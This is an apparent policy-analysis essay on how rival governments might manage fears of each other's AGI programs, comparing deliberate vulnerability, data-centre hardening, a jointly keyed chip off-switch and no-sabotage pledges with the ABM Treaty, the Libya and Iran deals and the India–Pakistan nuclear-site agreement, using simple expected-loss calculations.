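The two governments could make pauses safer by agreeing that the developer must stop the suspicious work until the check is over. Inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty can monitor vehicles leaving a site while they negotiate access. Someone could copy a model out over a network, so the developer would also have to cut the data center's outside connections. This would be costly for a harmless program with customers. If a government had to pay for the interruption when its alarm proved false, it would have less reason to demand one casually.

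An agreed pause before retaliation is easier to justify. Retaliating the same day does not recover a laboratory's ruined training run, and its government can usually retaliate just as effectively a month later. During the pause, the victim could still disconnect computers and remove intruders. A few days would not be enough. A 72-hour pause starting with Hugging Face's disclosure would have ended two days before OpenAI took responsibility. A 30-day pause would have lasted past that admission but ended before METR's report. A real saboteur could exploit such a long pause by attacking again, so the agreement should let the victim end it early if the attacks continue.

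## Keeping AI projects deliberately vulnerable

A government can safely take time to check a warning about a rival's AI program only if it will still be able to stop the program afterwards. A developer might therefore reassure a rival by leaving its own program open to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to stay "visible and vulnerable" to each other partly for this reason. Mazarr, Mueller and Frelinger, all writing for RAND, recommend protecting AI infrastructure instead.

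### How exposure buys time

Suppose a government sees a 5% chance that a rival program will cross the threshold within six months and a 35% chance that it will cross later. As before, a crossing causes a loss of 100, and an attack causes a loss of 10 and works half the time. Suppose also that in six months the government will know whether the program is going to cross.

An attack today has an expected loss of 10 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 100, or 30. If the government waits, the chance of an early crossing adds an expected loss of 5. It then attacks only if the program proves dangerous, which adds 0.35 × (10 + 50), or 21. The total for waiting is 26, which is lower, so the government waits and does not attack the 60% of programs that would never have crossed.

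Now suppose the developer is about to move the program into bunkers, where an attack would work only 10% of the time. Attacking later would then be no better than doing nothing, and the expected loss from waiting would rise to 40.

| State of the program | Loss if the government attacks now | Loss if it waits | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays exposed | 30 | 26 | Wait |
| In bunkers within six months | 30 | 40 | Attack |
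| Already in bunkers | 46 | 40 | Hold off |

The program is equally far from the threshold in all three rows. It is in danger only while the bunkers are under construction, because the rival's chance to stop it is about to disappear. A rumor can have the same effect. If the government assigns the rumor a probability of q, the expected loss from waiting is 26 + 14q, which exceeds 30 once q is above 29%.

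States also fortify data centers for reasons unrelated to AGI. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Six unnamed sources told Reuters that by September the UAE was revising its plans for a 5-gigawatt AI project (The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026)). Stan (2026) reports in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* that smaller, hardened sites would replace a single ten-square-mile campus. Warner (2026) lists the project in *UAE infrastructure moves underground* among those the country might put below ground. A satellite analyst who saw similar digging at a Chinese or American laboratory could not tell whether the owner feared drones or was preparing a breakout.

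### The 1972 treaty on missile defenses

The Soviet Union and the United States once agreed to stay vulnerable to each other's missiles. Suppose each has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the other's. The victim could still fire 100, which is enough to deter the attack. But if the attacker had defenses that could stop 95 missiles, only five would get through, and striking first might look tolerable. Defenses that would be nearly useless against a full attack of 1,000 missiles can therefore encourage a first strike.

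Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (the ABM Treaty) in Moscow in May 1972. It barred each country from defending its whole territory against ballistic missiles but allowed each two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. Each area could have a radius of up to 150 km and hold up to 100 interceptors and 100 launchers. An American commentary with the same title adds that the two areas had to be at least 1,300 km apart so they could not merge into a regional defense.

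Other rules made it harder to prepare a larger system in secret. The two sides could not develop, test or deploy defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. They also could not build rapid-reload launchers or give air defense missiles the ability to stop long-range ballistic missiles. New early-warning radars had to be at the edge of each side's territory and face outward, because a radar in the interior could help guide interceptors.

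Each country used its own satellites and other "national technical means" to check the other's compliance. Neither was allowed to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately hide what the other needed to check, but neither had to change its existing construction practices. A Standing Consultative Commission dealt with ambiguous activities, accidental interference and proposed amendments.

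In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union cut the allowance to one defended area each. The United States kept the right to defend a missile field, and the Soviet Union kept the right to defend Moscow. Each could switch once to the other option after giving notice.

The commentary reports that whenever the United States raised a complaint in the commission, the Soviet Union either stopped the activity or provided information that resolved it. This could take years. In 1983, American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, and the Soviet Union did not admit until 1989 that the radar violated the treaty.

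The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardized its supreme interests. President Bush gave that notice on December 13, 2001, arguing that the greatest threats now came from terrorists and "rogue states" and that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against their missiles (Bush, 2001, *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*). The withdrawal took effect on June 13, 2002 (Bush, 2002, *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*).

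### How well the analogy fits AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use the treaty as a model for an understanding between AI powers not to fortify their data centers. Each power would then know it could still stop the other's bid for dominance.

The ABM Treaty, however, preserved each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, and even let each side defend some of its retaliatory missiles. A government that misjudged its rival's plans could still respond later, so it did not need to act on a doubtful estimate. An exposed data center preserves the rival's ability to attack first, which is useful only before the program crosses the threshold. Mazarr points out that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck might be able to prevent the strike. The rival therefore has to decide whether to strike before that point, using whatever evidence it has.

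Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is not retaliation, but they think it is unhelpful to judge it by the assumptions of nuclear deterrence, which has itself survived strain on those assumptions. This defense is reasonable, but it also means that the treaty's thirty-year record is weak evidence that exposed data centers would keep the peace.

Nuclear vulnerability was also harder to escape. In the Perry World House collection, Mueller attributes it far more to the physical difficulty of missile defense than to any American desire to remain vulnerable. An AI developer can remove some vulnerabilities by repairing its software, which satellites could not detect. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a philosophical paper, suggests that large projects may use so many AI systems to fix bugs that even well-resourced states struggle to hack them. An agreement could limit bunkers and air defenses, but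 it would be very difficult to verify that a company had left its software insecure.

Private ownership is another difficulty. Governments owned the interceptors, which had no other use, whereas private companies own most American AI infrastructure and sell reliable service. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that after the Iranian strikes, Amazon could not restore data that had existed only at two of the damaged sites, but most customers recovered by using copies elsewhere. Banning such copies would harm ordinary customers, but keeping them also lets an AI program survive sabotage. Mueller notes that the American industry's scale and redundancy would make it physically hard to keep vulnerable enough, and that private ownership would make it politically hard.

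Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. But a saboteur would need to hit far fewer if frontier research depends on a few very large sites. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that better algorithms, better hardware and training spread over many locations will eventually make such sites unnecessary. If so, rivals would gradually lose the opportunity for sabotage even if nobody built bunkers.

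The most serious problem is that a weakness left open to one rival can be exploited by everyone else too. Suppose ten criminal groups and smaller states each have an independent 3% chance per year of exploiting a weakness left open for Beijing. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 26%. If someone steals the developer's algorithms, a second program may suddenly be much closer to the threshold, which would alarm the rival that the weakness was meant to reassure.

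Recent attacks on data centers had nothing to do with AGI. A Russian university aligned with the Kremlin estimated that Russia was as much as three to five years behind the United States and China in AI. Ukraine still struck Yandex's data centers, which held American chips that Russia will have trouble replacing. Vulnerability can therefore badly harm a program that is far from the AGI threshold without doing anything to protect it. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty over a similar problem, because the agreement with Moscow limited American defenses against third parties.

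Finally, the treaty's six months' notice suited a technology that took many years to deploy. But in the earlier example, giving six months' notice of a move into bunkers would set off the attack that staying exposed was meant to prevent.

### Mueller's three approaches

In his Perry World House chapter, Mueller calls the three strategies described earlier "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond" and "reassure and reward".

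To *protect and preempt*, a state can intercept attackers, hide, disguise or harden targets, or keep spare capacity at home and in allied countries so that it can rebuild. It can also attack the rival's means of attack first, but this risks starting the war it wants to avoid. Protection does not depend on anyone believing a promise, but the state pays for it in advance, and an attacker can look for remaining weak points.

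Mueller warns that poor odds will not deter a hacker who loses almost nothing by trying. Under the decision rule, if the hacker loses 1 when an attempt fails, better security that cuts the chance of success from 20% to 5% raises the cutoff for attacking from 5% to 20%. If the hacker loses only 0.1, the cutoff is just 2% even after the improvement.

*Threaten and respond* relies on retaliation, which may be cheaper than protecting everything, especially for countries that already have powerful armed forces. Damaging the attacker's AI industry in return might not be enough to deter it, because a state that is losing the race may gladly sacrifice its weaker program to stop a stronger one. Threats of heavier retaliation are less believable when the attack is small, and any retaliation requires knowing who attacked. Putting data centers near civilians would make threats more credible by making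 an attack seem more likely to escalate, but it would also endanger those civilians.

*Reassure and reward* covers technology sharing, joint development, openness about intentions and deliberate vulnerability. Mueller cautions that a hostile reputation changes slowly and that foreigners believe actions over words. Vulnerability reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could inflict enough damage to stop misbehavior. Rewards work best when they continue as long as the recipient behaves well, since either side can abandon a one-time bargain.

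States will combine these approaches, but Mueller concludes that "one cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." He favors measures that avoid this trade-off, such as spare capacity, which gives a country little ability to attack anyone, and better methods of tracing cyberattacks, which help it retaliate against the right state. He also recommends that states simulate attacks on their own defenses, because the worst weaknesses may not be obvious.

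### Two strategies built on resilience

Frelinger and Mueller develop the case for protection in their AGI Rideout strategy, published in April 2026. They took inspiration from the changes that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. Under the strategy, the United States would make its AI industry resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave future leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win or slow the race.

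Resilience lowers s for anyone who attacks American data centers, whereas the military measures lower L, the loss the United States expects from a Chinese crossing. If that loss were 30 instead of 100, Washington's cutoff for attacking would rise from 20% to 67%, and it would be much less likely to attack a harmless Chinese program by mistake. The military measures have an important advantage over deliberate vulnerability because they let a state reduce its own fear without asking its rival to reveal anything.

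Mazarr calls a related strategy Resilient Equilibrium. It combines restraint, including a pledge not to attack the other side's AI progress, with better intelligence on foreign programs and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. The most important element is resilience, which means hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure, and preparing society as a whole through stronger cybersecurity, disaster recovery, public training, practice at operating with damaged systems, and work to keep AI under control.

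Mazarr wants to recreate the guaranteed retaliation of the Cold War, so that no attacker could expect to use superintelligence and go unpunished. The broad program also fits the dangers he considers most likely, which are a series of separate incidents such as terrorists making pathogens or models causing harm on their own. Sabotaging a foreign laboratory would prevent few of these incidents.

However, his strategy conflicts with itself because he wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese programs while hiding parts of its own. If China did the same, each government would hide what the other most wanted to see. Dispersing and hardening known sites would avoid much of this problem. Resilience is also less reassuring to a government that fears a rival will lose control of its AI, because a program that outsiders cannot disable may be harder to stop in an emergency.

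### Whether hardening looks hostile

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a heavily hardened race would "invite panic and uncontrolled escalation". If a state ignored early sabotage and demands for transparency and kept hardening its AI projects, they would take this as confirmation of its "belligerent intentions".

A hardened site is stronger evidence of a threat when harmless developers seldom harden theirs. Suppose a government puts the chance that a program is near the threshold at 15%, and 80% of programs near the threshold are hardened. If only 10% of the other programs are hardened, seeing a hardened site raises the estimate to 59%. If 60% of them are hardened because their owners fear drones and thieves, the estimate rises only to 19%, still below the usual cutoff of 20%. Attacks like those in the Gulf and Russia will probably make hardening more common, and therefore weaker evidence of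 intentions. Refusing to talk or to allow any inspection would remain a better warning sign.

Hardening an AI project limits a rival's options, even if the motive is innocent. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on missile threats, "a dangerously unstable situation". If an opponent started hiding its work, for example, a state might wrongly believe that the opponent was training its most advanced system in a particular data center, and consider firing missiles at that data center. Even partial hardening could create this danger, since some states may lack the skill to break in and others may be unable to do enough damage. The paper notes that very damaging cyberattacks have been rare even in wars between countries with strong hackers.

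The earlier figures show when this argument holds. Covert cyber sabotage added 1 to the government's loss and worked 20% of the time, while missile strikes added 40 and worked 70% of the time. The government chooses the option with the lowest expected loss.

| Estimated chance of a crossing | If it can hack or use missiles | If it can only use missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Hacks | Holds off |
| 60% | Hacks | Uses missiles |
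| 80% | Uses missiles | Uses missiles |

Cybersecurity fully protects a program when the rival's estimate of the probability that it is near the AGI threshold is below 57%. Between 57% and 78%, it leads the rival to launch a missile strike instead of a hack. The warning in *Against racing to AGI* is therefore right for programs that a rival already thinks are probably near the threshold, but not for those it considers probably harmless. The developer of a harmless program still has to consider how the rival will interpret its precautions. In the example in which such developers rarely harden their programs, hardening raised the rival's estimate from 15% to 59%, just enough to justify a missile strike.

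### Narrower forms of vulnerability

A program can be more exposed to some dangers than to others. The developer could guard its models and algorithms closely against theft while leaving its buildings above ground and letting inspectors in. A rival does not need to be able to steal a model to stop its training.

Blocking theft while leaving a project open to sabotage works well against a dishonest employee with a portable drive, or a smuggler trying to send a large file out over the network. It works less well against hackers, because an intruder who can copy a model can often also corrupt it. Good protection against theft would therefore prevent much covert sabotage too, leaving the rival with the more violent options. Inspectors' access could also reveal targeting information.

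Physical defenses are easier to limit so that they stop small attackers but not major powers. The 100 interceptors that the ABM Treaty allowed could not have stopped a superpower's full arsenal, but they might have stopped a few missiles. AI powers could similarly allow each large data center enough air defense to stop a small drone attack but not a major power's missiles. Countries could explain new construction to a standing commission like the treaty's before rumors spread. The limits would need regular revision as drones improved. The United States left the ABM Treaty because it wanted more protection against smaller enemies than the treaty allowed.

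#### A jointly held off-switch

A more ambitious design would let a rival stop a program without creating a weakness that others could exploit. Suppose the chips at a declared data center run only if they receive a new digital permission every week. The developer's government, its rival and a neutral state each hold a key, and any two can renew the permission. The rival cannot stop the program alone, but it can if the neutral state also withholds its key. A hacker who stole one key could neither shut the data center down nor keep it running.

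The number of keys matters because a switch that needed the developer's consent would reassure nobody, while one the rival could use alone might stop harmless programs constantly. If a switch worked 95% of the time and cost its user 1, the cutoff would be about 1%, so even a slight suspicion would justify using it. If the user also had to pay compensation of 19, the cutoff would rise to about 21%.

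The two governments could also agree that stopping one program stops both. That would discourage the leader from stopping its rival's program without good reason, but the government that is behind might be willing to give up its own progress to halt the leader's. Compensation and a neutral vote would restrain both sides more evenly.

A mistaken shutdown would still do far less harm than a mistaken attack. The program would lose a few weeks while inspectors investigated, and nobody would have to rebuild a data center or decide whether to retaliate. For a program far from the threshold, this is the strongest argument for the design.

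The switch would control only the chips that have it. A developer could train on hidden chips, copy a model to another site, or remove the devices and finish its work before the rival responded. The rival would also have to trust hardware inside the developer's facility, which is as hard here as it is for certification. The rival would probably want to keep some ability to attack as a fallback, so the switch would reduce but not eliminate the need for physical vulnerability.

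Such an arrangement could, however, make the move to better protection safer. Each side could install and test the switches first, then strengthen its defenses in agreed stages, so that its rival never suddenly lost the power to stop it. Without a switch, the safest time to fortify is while rivals still think the program is far from the threshold. If the government in the first example thought the program had only a 10% chance of ever crossing, its expected loss would be 15 if it attacked before the bunkers were finished and 10 if it left the program alone. But companies have little reason to pay for bunkers that early, and Mueller expects them to resist sacrificing efficiency unless someone convinces them of the need.

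## Promises to spare programs that comply

A developer that leaves its program open to attack is relying on its rival not to attack as long as the program stays below the rival's redline. If the developer expects an attack whether or not it complies, it has no reason to comply.

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1966 that "the object of a threat is to give somebody a choice", which Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro quote in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021). In his example, "One more step and I shoot" also implies a promise not to shoot if the other person stops. Schelling thought such a promise was harder to make believable when the threat demands a retreat, because someone told to move back a mile may expect to be told to move back another. A rival should therefore find it easier to reassure a developer that has never started an intelligence recursion than one it is telling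 to shut down an existing project.

### When compliance is worth the risk

Suppose a state gains 10 if it complies and its rival spares it, and loses 30 if it complies and the rival attacks anyway. If it defies the rival, its expected loss is 10, for example from a 40% chance of an attack that does 25 in damage. An attack after compliance does more damage because the state has already given up some of its work and shown inspectors its facilities.

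If q is the chance that the rival spares a state that complies, complying is better when

10q − 30(1 − q) > −10,

or when q is above one half. At q = 0.6, complying has an expected loss of 6, so the state complies. At q = 0.4, the expected loss is 14, so it defies. Other values change how much trust it needs.

| Situation | Chance of being spared must exceed |
|---|---|
| Base example | 50% |
| Chance of attack after defiance doubles to 80% | 25% |
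| Disclosure raises the loss from an attack after compliance to 50 | 67% |
| Reward for compliance rises to 30 | 33% |

A stronger threat could make a state less likely to comply, although the second row seems to favor stronger threats. A government might make its threat more credible by planting malicious code in the state's data centers, and the state might take this as a sign that an attack is coming whatever it does. If q fell from 60% to 20% as a result, a state that would have complied would now defy, even though it needed a q of only 25% to comply.

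### The assurance dilemma

Steps that make a government's threat believable can make its promise of restraint less believable. The political scientist Reid Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma in *The Art of Coercion* (2025), and he gives several reasons why a government might punish a state that has complied.

The government may never have meant its promise. Japan, for example, kept negotiating with the United States in 1941 after it had decided on war. Or it may use one punishment to enforce several demands. South Africa's leaders saw little point in giving way over nuclear weapons in the 1980s, because they expected sanctions to continue until they ended apartheid.

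Other governments, or other parts of the same government, may also be able to attack. If three governments could each sabotage a program, and each had an independent 75% chance of sparing it, the chance that all three would spare it is only 42%. In the base example, the state would then refuse to comply, even though it trusted each government fairly well.

Finally, compliance may reveal something that makes a rival government want to attack. A developer that admits to a hidden project in order to shut it down may convince the rival that it has others. Pauly finds that Saddam Hussein admitted only what he thought his enemies already knew. During the 1990s, Saddam came to believe that no amount of cooperation would end the sanctions, and he told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

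Pauly recommends attaching a separate punishment to each demand, keeping control over anyone who might spoil the bargain, and telling the target privately what the coercer already knows. Coercion can still work despite the dilemma. He finds that 15 of 21 attempts to restrain nuclear programs by threats produced a concession, though some of these concessions were partial or temporary.

Cebul and his coauthors add that greater power makes the problem worse. A state that would probably win a conflict can more credibly threaten to start one, but it also has less reason to stop at its first demand. They suggest that a powerful state can compensate by building a reputation for restraint through keeping past bargains and not asking for more.

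In a 2018 experiment, 1,028 Americans imagined that China had demanded recognition of its claim to islands administered by Japan. Some read that China had military superiority in the region, and others read that the United States did. Participants also read either that China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or that it had pressed for further concessions.

Chinese superiority raised belief in China's threat by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale and lowered belief in its promise by about 0.2. A record of keeping the Vietnam deal raised belief in the promise by about 0.3 without weakening the threat, and made participants about 13% less willing to resist. Superiority also reduced resistance, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the promise. The experiment therefore supports the claim that power undermines assurances, but not the stronger claim that it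 makes coercion fail. Its participants were also ordinary citizens with nothing at stake.

### Libya after 2003

In December 2003, Libya agreed to give up its nuclear weapons program after secret talks with the United States and Britain. The invasion of Iraq that year had frightened Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, but Pauly finds that fear alone did not produce a deal. Qaddafi worried that the two governments would disarm him and then attack.

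American and British negotiators had already settled the dispute over the Lockerbie airliner bombing separately. They also kept Israel and opponents in Washington out of the talks, and showed the Libyans intelligence about their nuclear purchases so that a confession would reveal little they didn't already know. When American forces captured Saddam, Qaddafi hesitated again, and Prime Minister Tony Blair spent half an hour on the phone reassuring him.

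Britain went further in June 2006, when it and Libya promised in writing not to use force against each other's territory or political independence. In 2011, British and American aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Qaddafi. According to the memoirs that Pauly examined, President Obama and his advisers barely discussed the 2003 bargain before they intervened. They were mainly concerned with preventing a massacre.

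Libya's compliance with the nuclear deal therefore did not protect Qaddafi once another issue became urgent. Defenders of the intervention can reasonably reply that nobody had promised to let him kill his own people, and that Washington had never given him a written security guarantee. But a government deciding whether to disarm wants to know whether anyone will attack it, whatever the reason. In 2018, a North Korean vice foreign minister said her country had built up its strength to avoid Libya's fate.

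Libya could do little to punish the states that attacked it, whereas China and the United States could each retaliate against the other. Pauly expects promises between equals to be more believable for this reason. Libya had also given up its equipment, but a compliant AI developer might keep most of its chips and researchers, so it could resume its work if its rival broke the promise. Unlike Libya, however, the victim of covert sabotage might not know who attacked it.

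### The Iran deal after 2018

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although the Trump administration had earlier certified that Iran was complying. Pauly treats the result as a natural experiment. Iran's oil exports had fallen to just over a million barrels a day when it made concessions between 2013 and 2015. They fell to that level again in mid-2018 and to below half a million in 2020, but this time Iran made no concessions. It gradually broke the deal's limits and eventually enriched uranium to 60%.

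The comparison is suggestive, but Washington's demands had changed along with Iran's trust in American promises. There were now twelve demands, which went well beyond the nuclear program, and Iran might have rejected them even if it had believed the sanctions would end. Pauly also acknowledges an earlier episode that does not fit his theory. In 2003, the invasion of Iraq frightened Iran into scaling back its weapons work without any assurance. However, Iran hid some of that work instead of ending it, and a government that fears a secret AI program would not want the same result.

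When talks resumed in 2021, Iran wanted a guarantee that no future American president would abandon the deal again. A senior American official called this "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make." The talks broke off that June, and the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites four years later gave Iran another reason to doubt such promises.

An AI agreement signed in 2027 would face the same difficulty when a new American president takes office in January 2029. The two governments could have the agreement expire before then, which would make its promises more believable but give a developer little reason to make lasting concessions.

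The Iran deal is a poor guide to detecting a breach, because Washington announced its withdrawal and Iran could measure its lost oil sales. A promise not to sabotage an AI program only requires a government to refrain from acting. Pauly thinks this is easier to promise than lifting sanctions already in force, but it is much harder for the other side to confirm.

### The India–Pakistan agreement

India and Pakistan have kept up a narrower promise for decades. In December 1988 they agreed not to take any action aimed at destroying or damaging each other's nuclear installations. The agreement took effect in January 1991. Every January 1, each government gives the other a list of its sites covered by the agreement, with their coordinates. Neither publishes the lists or inspects the other's sites.

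India and Pakistan exchanged lists of their nuclear assets in January 2025, as ABC News reported in *Pakistan and India conduct annual exchange of lists of nuclear assets*. That April, terrorists killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, and India suspended its treaty with Pakistan on sharing the Indus rivers, according to Hindustan Times' *9 years of talks, 2 nations, one deal* (2026). The two countries fought for four days in May.

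India and Pakistan exchanged lists of their nuclear installations the following January, even though relations were still frozen (RNA Media, *India, Pakistan Exchange Nuclear Installations List Under 1988 Pact Despite Frozen Ties*, 2026). India's foreign ministry said it was the 35th consecutive exchange (Rediff, *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations*, 2026).

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a country has broken a ban on attacking nuclear sites. Afterward, people speculated that India had attacked a nuclear facility at Kirana Hills in Pakistan. In August 2026, General Anil Chauhan, India's former defense chief, denied that India had deliberately struck the site. But he said an Indian loitering munition, a drone that circles while it looks for a target, might have hit it by accident after failing to find a radar,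 as The Week reported in *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026). An accident would not break a ban on deliberate attacks, but Pakistan would have had to judge India's intentions during the fighting, 15 months before Chauhan's explanation.

The agreement shows that rivals can give each other the locations of sensitive sites every year and keep doing so after a war. But the sites may have been safe for reasons other than the promise, since both countries have nuclear weapons and an attack on a reactor could spread radiation across the border. A damaged data center would not spread radiation, and one that supported military operations would be a tempting target in a war.

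The promise is also unconditional, so neither country has to prove that it has limited its nuclear program. Under MAIM, a government could excuse an attack by claiming that the developer had crossed the redline first.

### Promises not to sabotage AI

A developer might mistake covert sabotage for an accident. In 2024, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. It attributed most of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. If such failures occur at random, a count that size commonly varies by about 20 in either direction, so a saboteur could cause 20 more without making the total clearly suspicious. A more careful saboteur might corrupt the model without interrupting its training.

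#### A mutual pledge

Mazarr proposes a mutual no-attack pledge, under which Washington could make its promise official doctrine and be more open about its military posture. He admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, but he thinks a pledge would be a basis for further steps, such as cooperation against terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons.

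His pledge would also protect programs near the threshold, which MAIM's advocates would not accept. They might agree to a version that covers only programs below a redline. Under either version, the victim would be the most likely to notice covert sabotage but would struggle to prove who was responsible.

Each government could support its pledge by revealing and removing any malicious code it had planted in the other's data centers. The other side could confirm that this code had been there, but not that there was no more.

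Removing planted sabotage code would also prevent attacks that nobody wants anymore. In 1940, a German commander threatened to bomb Rotterdam unless it surrendered. The city gave in, but his order to stop the raid reached the air base too late, and the bombers dropped 60 tons of explosives. Code planted before an AI agreement could similarly do damage after it.

#### Published criteria for attack

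A government could publish the conditions under which it would sabotage an AI program and promise not to do so for any other reason. Otherwise, a developer that proved it was far from recursion might still fear an attack over its military work. Pauly describes a similar fear in North Korea, which suspects that Washington would respond to a nuclear deal by relabeling its sanctions as punishment for missiles or human rights abuses.

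Mueller, in the Perry World House collection, warns that an explicit redline lets an opponent safely approach the line, when a vaguer threat might have kept the opponent further away. That is a drawback for deterrence, but a state with a harmless program needs to know what it can do without being sabotaged.

Other countries could compare an open attack with the published criteria and judge whether the attacker had broken its promise. For covert attacks, the government making the promise could also commit to admitting any sabotage within 48 hours and naming the criterion that justified it. Unclaimed sabotage would then count as a breach if investigators could trace it to that government.

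Hendrycks and Khoja think anonymous sabotage can still deter, but a state cannot build a reputation for restraint without giving up deniability. In 2017, anonymous hackers used a program called WannaCry to lock files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 from each victim. Only about 300 had paid after a week, and many victims doubted that paying would get their files back.

#### Protected status for certified facilities

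Two governments could exchange lists of data centers, as India and Pakistan do with nuclear sites, and promise not to attack any that hold a valid certificate. If a certificate lapsed, the agreed checks would have to take place before the site lost its protection.

Certifiers would be better placed than foreign governments to detect covert sabotage. They could use the developer's records to repeat a failed part of a training run on trusted machines. If the repeat succeeded, they could test the original chips for faults and look for signs that someone had altered the software. They might establish that someone had tampered with the run but not learn who. The developer could also have staged the damage to discredit its rival, so the certifiers would need access to the original equipment before the developer could change it.

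The promise would bind only the governments that made it. A certificate from Washington and Beijing would not have protected the Russian and Gulf data centers attacked in 2026. The two governments would also have to decide whether protection continued if they went to war with each other.

#### Benefits that continue with compliance

A state that receives regular benefits for complying will quickly notice if they stop. It can then suspend its own concessions, so neither side has to trust the other for long. Mueller recommends designing such agreements to give both sides as little reason as possible to break them.

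The benefits can still end for reasons unrelated to compliance. In August 2023, the United States agreed to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue in return for the release of five detainees. Iran released them, and the money went to Qatar, which was to oversee its use. Before Iran had received any of it, Hamas attacked Israel, and the United States persuaded Qatar to freeze the money again.

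Access to foreign markets would be a safer reward for an AI program than advanced chips, the obvious choice, because more chips would shorten the program's breakout time. Even uninterrupted benefits would not prove that a rival was keeping its promise, because it could secretly sabotage the program while still providing them.

#### Penalties for breaking the promise

Each government could deposit assets with a neutral state, and a joint panel could award some of them to the victim of a broken promise. The panel would need to distinguish sabotage from accidents. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 suspicious failures are sabotage. If the panel correctly blames the rival for 10% of these and wrongly blames it for 1% of the 980 accidents, it will impose about 12 penalties, 10 of them for accidents. Few governments would risk large deposits on such unreliable rulings.

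Small penalties might be enough to protect programs that are far from the threshold. In the earlier example, covert sabotage added 1 to the attacking government's loss and worked 20% of the time. If that government puts the chance of a crossing at 7%, it expects to lose 7 if it holds off and 6.6 if it sabotages the program, so breaking its promise gains it only 0.4. If there is a 10% chance that the panel will blame it, a penalty of more than 4 outweighs that gain.

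If the government puts the chance that the program will cross the threshold at 25%, it gains 4 from sabotage, and the penalty would have to exceed 40 to deter it. The developer can therefore rely on a modest penalty only if it has already convinced its rival that its program is probably far from the threshold.
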